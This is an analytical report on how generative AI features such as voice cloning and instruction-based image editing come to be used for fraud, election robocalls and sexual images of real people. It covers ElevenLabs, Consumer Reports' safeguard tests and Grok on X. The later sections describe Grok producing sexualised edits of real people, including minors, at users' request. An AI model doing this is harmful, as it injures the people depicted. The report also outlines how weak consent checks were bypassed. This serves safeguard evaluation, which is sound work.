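# How harmless AI product features come to be used for fraud and abuse, and whether developers can predict it

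## What turns a harmless feature into a tool for abuse

Photo editors that can change a person's expression are ordinary consumer products, and most people use them to fix a portrait in which someone was scowling. In 2023, someone altered photographs of Indian wrestlers whom police had detained at a protest, so that the wrestlers appeared to be smiling. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the case among reported misuses of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request.

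Much of the recorded abuse of generative AI involves features that are working normally. A company builds a feature for ordinary customers, such as one that copies a voice, retouches a picture, animates a face or writes code, and other people use it for fraud, impersonation, extortion or sexual imagery of someone who never agreed to it. Whether the company could have predicted this depends partly on what the company did and partly on the feature itself, since some features are far more useful to abusers than others.

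### Terms

A *feature* is something a product lets its users do, such as copying a voice from a recording. Its *intended use* is what the developer built and advertised it for, such as narrating an audiobook. *Misuse* is deliberate use of a working feature to harm someone, against the developer's stated rules. *Transfer* occurs when a feature built for a harmless use becomes a practical tool for misuse. The definition includes "practical" because a patient enough person can abuse nearly anything.

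An *affordance* is what a product's design makes easy to do, as opposed to what the underlying model, the trained program that generates the output, is able to do. A company can greatly change the affordance without changing the model's abilities, for example by putting an edit button beside the pictures on a social network, as X did with its Grok model.

Misuse is different from malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, though people often group them together. In a malfunction, the system fails at its job without anyone necessarily intending harm, as when a chatbot invents court rulings and a lawyer cites them. In an attack, someone targets the AI product itself, for example by corrupting its training data or extracting the model from the company that owns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts misuse and malfunction in separate categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026),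 a classification for auditors, puts misuse and attacks in separate sub-groups and keeps both apart from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

Engineers fix a malfunction by making the product work better, but a better product is often more useful to an abuser. Marchal and colleagues observe that many common forms of misuse depend on qualities that developers are working to improve, such as photographic realism. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions, is harder to classify because the person attacks a *safeguard* (any measure that prevents, limits or traces misuse) in order to misuse the feature behind it.

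### Five changes that make abuse practical

Most harmless features never become tools for abuse. When one does, some of the same five changes tend to be present, but seldom all five.

The most obvious factor is lower cost. In phishing, a sender uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up money or passwords. Generic phishing has long been cheap, but spear phishing, in which the sender studies one target and writes to that person alone, was expensive. It was rare largely because of the labour of writing each message. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5, already a modest model at the time, could generate a personalised message for less than a cent.

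A fall in the skill required is a separate factor, because a task can take an expert little effort and still be beyond everyone else. For many years, for example, skilled users of Photoshop have fabricated sexual images of other people. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that once somebody has adapted an image model to make such images and shared it, non-experts can make them much more easily.

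Whether a feature becomes a tool for abuse also depends on what it accepts as input. A program that draws an imaginary face harms nobody in particular, but if it accepts a photograph of a real person, the user can pick a victim. The same is true of voice recordings, and of property such as a company's logo or an author's book. A real person's recognisable face, body or voice is called their *likeness*, and likenesses are easy to find because most people have left pictures and recordings of themselves online.

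The risk of abuse also depends partly on how much work a person must do to use the output for fraud. A generated script for a fraudulent phone call still needs a convincing caller, but a feature that speaks in an imitated voice during the call removes that need. In one case that Marchal and colleagues collected, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a live video call with AI-generated imitations of several co-workers.

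The remaining change is repetition at scale. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes an old trade-off in computer crime between depth and breadth. An attacker could spend weeks on one rich target or send something generic to millions, but could almost never do both. This protected ordinary people from tailored attacks because they were not worth an attacker's time. Software that automatically tailors each attempt weakens that protection.

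Not every abuse depends on all of these changes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate needs a photograph and a tool that takes little skill to use, but doesn't need scale. A fraud ring that phones pensioners in imitations of their grandchildren's voices needs all five changes.

### One model, two products

Imagine one voice model inside two products. A publisher installs it in an audiobook studio that holds only the voices of narrators under contract. Another firm puts it on a public web page that takes any short recording and returns speech in the same voice. Hardly any of the five changes apply to the studio, and nearly all of them apply to the web page, yet the model is identical down to the last number. (ElevenLabs' public beta of early 2023 was much closer to the web page.)

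Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew the general conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their main example is again phishing. A phishing email may only tell someone that a project deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model can't see, and the text looks like ordinary email between colleagues. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any email. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

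The AI Snake Oil essay makes an exception for sexual imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it and which a model should always refuse to produce. It treats adult nudity as an in-between case because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted agreed. Many developers choose to refuse all nudes, since this takes little away from honest users. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Both positions require developers to examine the product as customers will meet it, including its buttons, price, sign-up rules and logs, because a test of the bare model would have given the same result for the audiobook studio and the web page.

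When a developer releases a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), other people build the products and decide what users can do with them. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer cannot withdraw copies already in circulation and by default does not see what people do with those copies.

### When abuse pays

For abuse that aims at money, a rough condition ties the five changes together. An attempt is worth making when

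$$pV > c + qL$$

*p* is the chance the attempt succeeds, *V* the gain if it does, *c* the cost of one attempt, *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* its size. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) applies a similar rule to phishing and values the offender's working hours at a wage.

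The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one attempt in two hundred succeeds (*p* = 0.5%), that a success brings in $2,000, and that the expected penalty *qL* is $2. The expected gain per attempt is 0.005 × $2,000, or $10. If each attempt takes a skilled person about an hour to prepare, at *c* = $50, the expected cost is $52 and the abuser loses $42 on average. If a new feature cuts *c* to $1, the expected cost falls to $3 and the abuser makes $7 on average. Attempts become profitable once *c* drops below $8, even though victims are no more gullible and the law is no more lenient than before.

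At *c* = $1, the abuser would break even with a success rate of 0.15%, or three successes in every 2,000 attempts. This is why unreliable output hinders a criminal less than a paying customer. Carlini and colleagues note that if a tenth of attempted break-ins fail because the model imagined a weakness, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the takings. Scale matters because they calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of preparing it. If the example included an invented set-up cost of $5,000, an abuser making a profit of $7 an attempt would need 715 attempts to recover it, which someone working by hand might never manage.

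A borrowed voice or face raises *p*, because people trust those they recognise. A lower skill requirement reduces *c* most for people who previously could not have done the job at all. Safeguards have the opposite effect. A consent check or an account ban adds to *c*, and records that let investigators trace a user raise *q*. In the example, a safeguard has to add more than $7 to the cost of each attempt before the abuser gives up. This threshold is useful for judging a check that an honest customer passes once but a fraudster must defeat again for each new account.

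The condition fails when the motive is not money. Carlini and colleagues limit their analysis to profit and name curiosity, ideology, disruption and espionage as motives it leaves out. Harassment is another. Widening *V* to cover spite or votes would make it impossible to measure, and the condition would then only describe whatever people did. The right-hand side is still useful, because even a weak motive is enough when an attempt takes a few minutes and seems to carry no risk.

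Another weakness of the condition is that its five quantities are not independent. *Cybercrime and Punishment*, which extends the economist Gary Becker's model of crime to computer crime, finds that heavier penalties lead offenders to put in more effort, which makes their crimes more likely to succeed. In that model, successful crimes leave too little evidence for a prosecution, so a larger *L* can also increase *p*. The condition also doesn't predict how much harm paid abuse will do, only where it will appear, because *V* is the abuser's gain, which may be unrelated to the victim's loss.

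### What the records contain

If ordinary features are the main route to abuse, the recorded cases should mostly involve people using products as built, with comparatively few break-ins to the AI systems themselves. Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and two other Google units, looked at this using media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They collected the reports with a tool that monitors social networks, blogs and news sites, and with their own keyword search. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 191 cases remained. Two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in each report, and a case could have several labels. They settled disagreements by discussion and revised the categories as they went.

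In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited what the systems could do. The largest cluster was imitating or altering real people, or inventing false ones. The most common goal was to sway public opinion (27%), followed by making money from content or services (21%), scams and fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). In a breakdown of tactics by goal, attacks on AI systems make up 30 of 249 entries, and 28 of those 30 were research demonstrations. The other two, neither of them a fraud, were a tool artists use to spoil their pictures for companies that collect training data without permission, and a chatbot that somebody had stripped of its restrictions.

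The data come from news reports, which favour this result to some extent. Journalists notice a fake video of a politician but rarely a jailbreak that nobody publicises, and they seldom report whether the maker of an abusive image had to bypass a filter. Marchal and colleagues also use a broader definition of misuse than the one above, which includes attacks on systems and some conduct that broke no product's rules, such as undisclosed AI images in political campaigns. These distortions are probably too small to reverse the gap. The study period ended before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were in common use, so the figures are best read as a record of that period.

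Newer counts are consistent with this, although none repeats the exact comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from two public databases, defining an incident as a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. Where a report left the outcome unclear, the coders assumed the worst plausible one. They recorded malicious use in 198 incidents, compared with 19 in which somebody got past a model with adversarial prompts and 13 in which a safety feature failed. Most of the harm fell on people who had not been using the system. This matters for whether developers can anticipate abuse, because the people who get hurt are not customers and have no easy way to complain to the developer.

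In the same study, Li and colleagues found only six incidents of "unanticipated use", in which a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of its system. This figure is weak evidence of whether developers usually foresee such uses, because the study's coders classified incidents from public reports, which hardly ever reveal what a developer expected.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count so far, with 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 involving all kinds of AI, including driver assistance. Language models did most of the classification, and their labels closely matched a human coder's for 100 incidents. Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%), but this category includes disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks as well as fraud. For 1,706 of those, almost half, the records name no organisation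 that provided or deployed the system, so they can't be used to check what the developer knew beforehand.

### Compared with what?

Even if all these numbers are right, the feature may have added little. Swindlers impersonated relatives on the telephone long before software could copy a voice, and forgers worked without image models. If a new product only duplicates what abusers already have, restricting it burdens honest users and protects nobody. The relevant measure is therefore *marginal risk*, the difference a product makes relative to some baseline, rather than *absolute risk*, the total.

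Kapoor and colleagues made this objection most carefully. They argue that an analysis of misuse should identify the threat and the people behind it, establish how much of the abuse already exists, describe current defences, show evidence of what the new technology adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven published studies of misuse they checked were incomplete by this standard. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, for the reasons of skill and targeting described above, and thought defence would be hard.

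So the objection does not always favour the developer, and its chief merit is that it separates the cases where it does from those where it doesn't. Its conclusions also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, and by May 2025 Carlini and colleagues had reported that language models could already find and exploit simple flaws in little-used programs. The framework itself states that its assessments are expected to change as models improve, and that it cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

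The usual reply is that marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Under the second comparison, every release can look harmless while total risk rises. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general but objects to a version in which a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released something similar with weaker ones. The danger is that risk grows through small increases that nobody notices, a "boiling frog" effect.

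The cost condition shows how this can happen. With the same invented numbers, suppose that three products appear one after another and each halves the cost of an attempt, from $50 to $25, then $12.50, then $6.25. Only the third makes the abuse profitable, because it brings the cost below $8. But it also saves the abuser the least money per attempt, so anyone who compared each product only with the one before it would rate the third as the least important.

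A second reply to "Photoshop could already do this" is that Photoshop had the capability, but using it took more money, skill and time. A fair comparison would consider how much the feature contributes to each of the five changes for the person most likely to abuse it. Sometimes it will contribute very little, and then the sceptic is right. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes a similar middle position, holding that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but that a comparison made on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow once others have modified the model.

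### Four checks on anticipation

An old document that mentioned a danger is poor evidence that the developer anticipated it, though somebody usually finds one after a scandal. A long enough list of risks will contain whatever happens next. If a mention were enough, the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed", from a Microsoft securities filing of January 2023, would count as foresight of almost any failure. The AI Snake Oil essay makes a related point about testing, that the answer to whether people can misuse a model is "always yes". Engineers can't act on a prediction that nothing could contradict. The warning may also have come from an academic whom nobody at the company had read, or from an employee whom a manager overruled.

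A better test looks at what the developer did before launch, and it has four parts.

| Check | What counts | What is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer name the misuse? | A dated statement that ties a particular abuse to this feature | A general remark that people may misuse AI |
| Did it test for the misuse? | An attempt to carry out the abuse on the product as customers would get it | Tests of the bare model, or of other harms |
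| Did it have a working safeguard? | A measure, active at launch, that stops, limits or traces an ordinary abuser | A ban in the terms of service |
| Did it change the release? | A delay, a narrower group of users, a function removed or restricted because of this risk | A promise to watch for problems |

A developer can pass the checks near the top of the table and fail those below. Naming a possible abuse takes little effort, but testing takes staff time, safeguards annoy customers, and changing a release means losing revenue or a lead over competitors. Passing the last check is therefore the strongest sign that the company believed its own warning. The order is not strict, however. A company that restricts a feature for an unrelated reason, such as copyright, may by luck block an abuse it never thought of, but it still fails the check on naming.

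The terms-of-service entry follows from how this report defines misuse. Misuse already breaks the developer's rules, so a rule alone cannot prevent it. A rule becomes part of a safeguard when somebody enforces it.

The four checks measure what a developer did, which doesn't settle whether the feature will be abused. Determined people may still abuse a feature whose developer did all four things, and abusers may happen to ignore one that was released carelessly. The public record is also thin, because companies publish only part of their testing and seldom explain why they delayed a launch. Where no evidence turns up, the fair entry is "no public record", because "no" would claim more than the evidence supports.

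## Voice cloning and impersonation

Voice cloning software works the same way whether it is used as intended or misused. An audiobook narrator who copies her own voice and a scammer who copies a stranger's both give it a recording and some text.

### How software copies a voice

A typical cloning system has two parts. An *encoder* turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds, including pitch, timbre and accent. Developers train it on speech from many people until recordings of one person give similar lists, whatever the words, and recordings of different people give different ones. A *generator*, also trained on many voices, then reads any text in the voice that the list describes:

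$$\text{speech} = G(\text{text},\ E(\text{recording}))$$

Here *E* is the encoder and *G* the generator. Commercial products differ in detail, but developers do the expensive training before any customer arrives. After that, copying a new voice requires only a new list of numbers, so a short recording can be enough. The start-up ElevenLabs (2023) announced a model that copied voices from samples as short as five seconds without further training.

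Voice conversion, a related technique, uses a second recording instead of text, so that one person's words come out in another person's voice with the original intonation. ElevenLabs' blog post *Voice Conversion* gives the example of an angry shout converted into the voice of the actor Morgan Freeman. If the software keeps too much of the shout, the result no longer sounds like Freeman, but if it keeps too much of Freeman's voice, the anger is lost.

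The formula's only inputs are a recording and a text, so it does not account for consent. The calculation is the same whether the speaker made the recording for this purpose or somebody took it from a video online. To check consent, a developer has to build a separate step before the encoder, and that step does not make the clone sound better.

Voice cloning has a variety of legitimate uses. ElevenLabs' main goal was dubbing that keeps the original speaker's voice in another language. It also listed audiobooks, podcasts, game characters, repairs to misspoken film lines, and speech for patients who had lost their voices, for example after treatment for throat cancer. Several of these uses require existing recordings. A patient who can no longer speak can't read out a consent phrase, which is one legitimate reason for a developer to accept uploaded files.

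### The ElevenLabs beta

ElevenLabs probably wrote about the risk of misuse before it released its product. The ethics section of its post *Voice Conversion* lists fraud, defamation and disinformation as possible misuses, and cites a 2020 case in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive by phone to obtain a $35 million bank transfer. The post is undated but most likely from 2022, because in it the company promised a dubbing tool "early next year", and by January 2023 it was promising that tool for later the same year.

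The protections in the post were weak. ElevenLabs promised to work only with clients who accepted terms against malicious use, to label its synthetic audio with a file description, and to help people claim rights over their voices. It also wrote that developers should introduce safeguards "at the time of development".

ElevenLabs opened its public beta on 23 January 2023. The announcement covered funding, narration, cloning and access for outside programmers, but did not mention misuse or consent. YouTube creators, publishers and programmers had already tried the product, but people who want to narrate their own videos are unlikely to discover what a troll would do with it. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, Associated Press, 2023) reported that anonymous users could at first clone voices for free.

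By Sunday 29 January, six days after the launch, clips in famous voices were circulating on the message board 4chan. Joseph Cox, of Vice's technology site Motherboard, described an imitation of the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and one of the commentator Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about a congresswoman. ElevenLabs did not say which clips came from its software. Cox's evidence linking them to the company was a 4chan post that contained many of the clips and a link to the beta. Reporters at The Verge then tried the product, cloned voices in seconds, and generated a clip of President Biden's voice announcing an invasion of Russia.

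On 30 January ElevenLabs tweeted about a "crazy weekend", acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and asked Twitter users for ideas. It said it could trace any generated audio to the user who made it. It was considering requiring card payments and identity documents, and manually reviewing every cloning request. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* adds that the company was considering requiring a sample of the voice reading a prompted text.

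None of these ideas required new technology, and ElevenLabs was able to list them within about a day of the clips appearing. WellSaid, a competing voice company, had already made consent a selling point. Ramirez (2022) set out its policy in *Why We Don't Do Deepfakes*, ten months before the beta, and named impersonation and fraud among the reasons for it. The post is marketing, but it is evidence that the industry was openly discussing the danger and a remedy.

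ElevenLabs' first safeguard involved payment details. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* lists the measures that followed: free users could no longer create custom voices, the company would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and it would offer a tool to detect AI-generated audio. The company launched the detector in June, after the service had gained more than a million users (ElevenLabs, 2023).

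Earlier restrictions might have prevented some of the abuse, although some abusers would certainly have gone elsewhere. Lajka found free software online with the same capabilities, and the Associated Press used one such tool to imitate two film actors within minutes. However, that test took place after the ElevenLabs launch and did not compare the tools for quality or convenience. The burst of clips came when a polished product was available that was free and required no skill.

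### The Biden robocall

Less than two days before polls opened in New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their votes for the November election, and the caller ID falsely displayed a number associated with a prominent person in state politics. The political consultant Steve Kramer took only 36 hours to create and send the call, according to the League of Women Voters, which sued him. He paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, Fortune (2024) reported, and said he meant to warn people about AI, not sway the result. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, and admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge.

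*Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how investigators traced the voice. The reporters ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' own detector, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the recording, cut it into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When the reporters ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the same detector, its estimate rose to 84%.

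ElevenLabs then identified the user and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter. It traced the user only after the calls had gone out, and only because an outside firm had repaired the evidence. The payment requirement was already in force and had not prevented the calls. The company also allowed clones of politicians where a listener would clearly recognise a parody.

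Murphy and colleagues also report that ElevenLabs had about 40 staff, five of them in content moderation, and that its chief executive said 99% of uses were positive. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months. If the same percentage applied to hours of audio, the other 1% would be more than a year of recordings.

In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which covers false caller numbers, not cloned voices. New Hampshire had charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer never appeared in the League's civil suit, so a federal court entered a default judgment that he had violated the Voting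 Rights Act, a telephone consumer law and two state laws. The court awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from making similar calls. Three telecoms and broadcasting companies settled the suit, in which ElevenLabs was not a defendant.

### Six products in 2025, and one again in 2026

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, as someone who had found a recording of a victim might.

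ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had a right to the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers easily met this requirement with existing audio. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone from another service. Thomas Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

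The sample was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study relied partly on what companies reported about themselves and that some never replied. Those limits matter little for the main finding, since one successful clone is enough to show that a tick-box does not prevent cloning. The study did not measure how often criminals use these six products.

ElevenLabs considered asking for a sample of prompted speech in January 2023, and it later had some users read phrases aloud before cloning. Two years on, the testers could still obtain a clone with a declaration. In the month of the assessment, ElevenLabs also began a partnership with Reality Defender, a detection company, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, but detection takes effect only after a clone exists.

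Speechify is the only one of the six with a public retest. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for state attorneys general and the US Federal Trade Commission, describes tests using the voices of one private individual and one public figure. Speechify still had the tick-box and now also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it did not check that the recording matched the script, and users could upload a file instead. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the New Hampshire robocall message.

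Speechify's cloning was free in 2025, but by July 2026 the company advertised it as part of a plan costing $19 a month. The complaint is one side's case, and no court has decided its legal claims, but another tester could easily repeat the sign-up steps it describes. There is no public record of a comparable retest of the other five products.

### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest detailed count of complaints that mention AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

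The FBI does not list voice cloning as a separate category. The closest category is "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, with losses of just over $5 million. Cloned voices may also have contributed to the $30 million lost to AI-related business email compromise, where fraudsters pose as executives to get payments, but the FBI does not separate voice from text in that figure.

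The $5 million figure could be far too low, because victims can't tell a cloned voice from a good mimic over the telephone. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a tearful call that Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, took from his "son", supposedly in jail after a car accident. He was about to wire money when his real son rang. Because Schildhorn sent nothing, a case like his would not add to a total of losses. But the figure could also be too high. Grandparent scams are older than cloning, and a frightened person can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a grandchild's and later attribute it to AI.

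The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the same gap would exist if the remaining frauds didn't use AI.

The FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to all imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, but did not separate out losses involving AI. Consumer Federation of America (2026) quoted this total when it announced its complaint against Speechify, although much of the money went to people posing as banks and government agencies, who seldom need to imitate a particular person's voice. Losses to cloned voices could therefore be lower than the $5 million, and because many victims never report, they could also exceed $3.5 billion.

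### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | Whom it hinders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent recording | People who have only found audio of the victim | Clones from other services; scripts that nobody checks |
| Blocked voices of public figures | Makers of celebrity and political clips | Every private person |
| Identity or payment check | People who fear discovery | Stolen or borrowed identities; people willing to be named |
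| Watermark | People who post clips where somebody scans for the mark | Live calls; audio from unmarked software |

A consent recording is the only one of these measures that addresses the missing input in the formula. It works best when the speaker has to read a new phrase each time and the software checks both the words and whether the voice matches the one to be cloned. A fraudster then has to defeat the check again for every victim. Descript's version came closest to this in the Consumer Reports test. Consent recordings still depend on the safeguards of other services, because a fraudster can clone the voice on a service with weak safeguards and use that clone to read the phrase.

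To prevent cloning of public figures' voices, a developer can store numerical descriptions of those voices and refuse any upload that closely matches one. A stricter threshold catches more imitations but also refuses more people who happen to sound like a public figure. This check might have stopped the Emma Watson clips and the robocall. It would not protect a pensioner from a scammer using a clone of a grandchild's voice, unless the grandchild was famous, and the FBI's distress figure covers frauds of that kind.

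Identity checks work mainly through the fear of punishment. Consumer Reports recommended them and told a Senate subcommittee that collecting customers' details was among the basic precautions it had found missing (Consumer Reports, 2025). Having to give a card number did not deter whoever made the Biden recording. Kramer spoke openly to reporters within weeks, which suggests that asking for his name would not have stopped him. Such a check would be a greater obstacle to a swindler with more reason to hide.

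A watermark is a signal that the developer adds to the audio for software to find later. ElevenLabs' detector instead looked for traces left by generation, but its result fell to 2% on a phone recording. Watermarks face the same problem, because telephone lines discard much of the sound. Even a watermark that survived would help only if the phone company or the handset checked for it during the call.

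The law adds little pressure to adopt any of these measures. The FTC's 2024 impersonation rule covers people who pose as governments and businesses. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals, such as a victim's grandchild.

### The four checks applied to ElevenLabs

| Check | Record before 23 January 2023 | Result |
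|---|---|---|
| Named the misuse? | A blog post, probably from 2022, on fraud, defamation and disinformation with cloned voices | Probably yes |
| Tested for it? | Early use by creators, publishers and programmers; no published attempt at abuse | No public record |
| Working safeguard? | Terms of use, and a claimed ability to trace audio to a user | Weak |
| Changed the release? | Free cloning for anonymous users | No public record of any change |

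The post links specific abuses to this feature and cites a real fraud. If it had a date, it would clearly count as naming the abuses in advance. It doesn't specifically mention the hateful celebrity clips, but they fall within defamation and disinformation, broadly understood.

Tracing is the hardest entry to judge. ElevenLabs said a week after launch that it could trace audio to the account that made it, so it probably could on the first day, and the robocall case later confirmed that it could find an account. But finding a free account opened anonymously doesn't identify anyone, so the 4chan users had little reason to fear being traced. Tracing became useful once cloning required a payment card, which ElevenLabs introduced only after the clips had spread. The company lost some free users and little else by requiring a card, and it could have done so on 23 January.

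## Image editing and sexual images of real people

People who edit a portrait usually want to stay recognisable, perhaps in better light or a different jacket, so a good editing tool keeps the face intact while changing everything else. The same capability lets someone make a sexual picture of a colleague from an ordinary photograph she posted herself.

### How an editor follows an instruction

In instruction-based editing, the user supplies a photograph and a sentence, such as "make the coat red", and the software returns a changed photograph. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, write this as

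$$R = S(I, T)$$

where *I* is the image, *T* is the text of the instruction and *S* is the whole system, including any filters around the model. The response *R* can be an edited picture, an error or a refusal.

Developers typically train the model on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction, and the picture as it should look after the change. After enough examples, the model can match an instruction to the relevant part of a new picture. It then generates an image that follows the instruction but otherwise stays close to the original, so the face, pose and room come out nearly the same.

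An image editing model uses the same operation to replace a blue coat with a red one and to remove the coat. It keeps the face and draws new content where the coat was. The photograph doesn't show what was under the coat, so the model draws something plausible, which may be a shirt or bare skin depending on the instruction. In an "undressed" picture, the face is real but the body is made up, and people who see it may not know that.

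A developer can make a model worse at generating nude images by leaving them out of its training data. But a model that can draw beach scenes can also draw people in bikinis, and shoppers and costume designers have good reasons to change the clothes in a photograph, so the developer mostly has to decide which edits to allow.

### What a safeguard has to judge

Whether an edit is abusive depends on the request, the person shown and the result. A filter that checks only one of these will miss many cases.

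The wording of a request is easy to check, but it often doesn't show whether the resulting image will be harmful. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people. In 42% of them, users asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. In 28%, users asked for a particular costume and typically supplied a second picture of it, so the text might be little more than "use this outfit". Other users asked for a different pose or a thinner fabric. Many of these requests would be harmless with a different photograph.

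Whether an edit is abusive can depend on who requests it. A shopper may want to see herself in a swimsuit, and a stranger may ask for the same picture of her. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented to the edit. X, however, had a good clue, because it has a record of which account posted a picture and which account is asking to change it.

Checking the finished picture before anyone else sees it can catch sexual content that the wording of the request hid. Yang and colleagues point out that classifiers for sexual images have been in use for over a decade. They also compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor. The model refused nothing when they ran it on their own machines, while Alibaba's online service, based on the same model, blocked 62% of attempts to edit pictures that were already sexual. But an undressing request normally starts from a clothed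 photograph, so checking the uploaded picture finds nothing wrong and the system has to check the output.

Even people find these judgements hard. When three members of Fontana's team labelled the same 200 conversations, they agreed substantially but not fully. They differed over whether the person was real, whether both pictures showed the same individual, and whether the result was intimate.

Their automated detector, which saw both the request and the result, flagged 2,643 of 50,041 image conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. The other 1,117 were false positives, about 2% of the harmless conversations. In the small validation test, the detector missed very few real cases. A developer using a filter this accurate would therefore stop most of the abuse and wrongly refuse roughly one honest request in forty or fifty. Some companies might think that too many, but they can calculate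 the rate before launch.

### Grok on X, from December 2025 to January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X. Users can tag Grok in a reply to any public post, and the answer appears in the same thread. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* recalls that in May 2025 Grok was already answering requests such as "remove her clothes" with edited pictures, and that it later began refusing them. In August xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's separate website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group.

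In late December X added an "edit image" button that let users change existing pictures. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates this to 29 December. By then, the Grok account had already posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, which AI Forensics date to 28 December.

On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Interest then rose sharply, and requests peaked on 2 January. Deepfake Watch cites a news agency's count of 102 attempts to digitally undress women in ten minutes at the peak.

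Most of this happened in replies to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for an image. In one thread, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and Grok sexualised the picture when other users asked it to.

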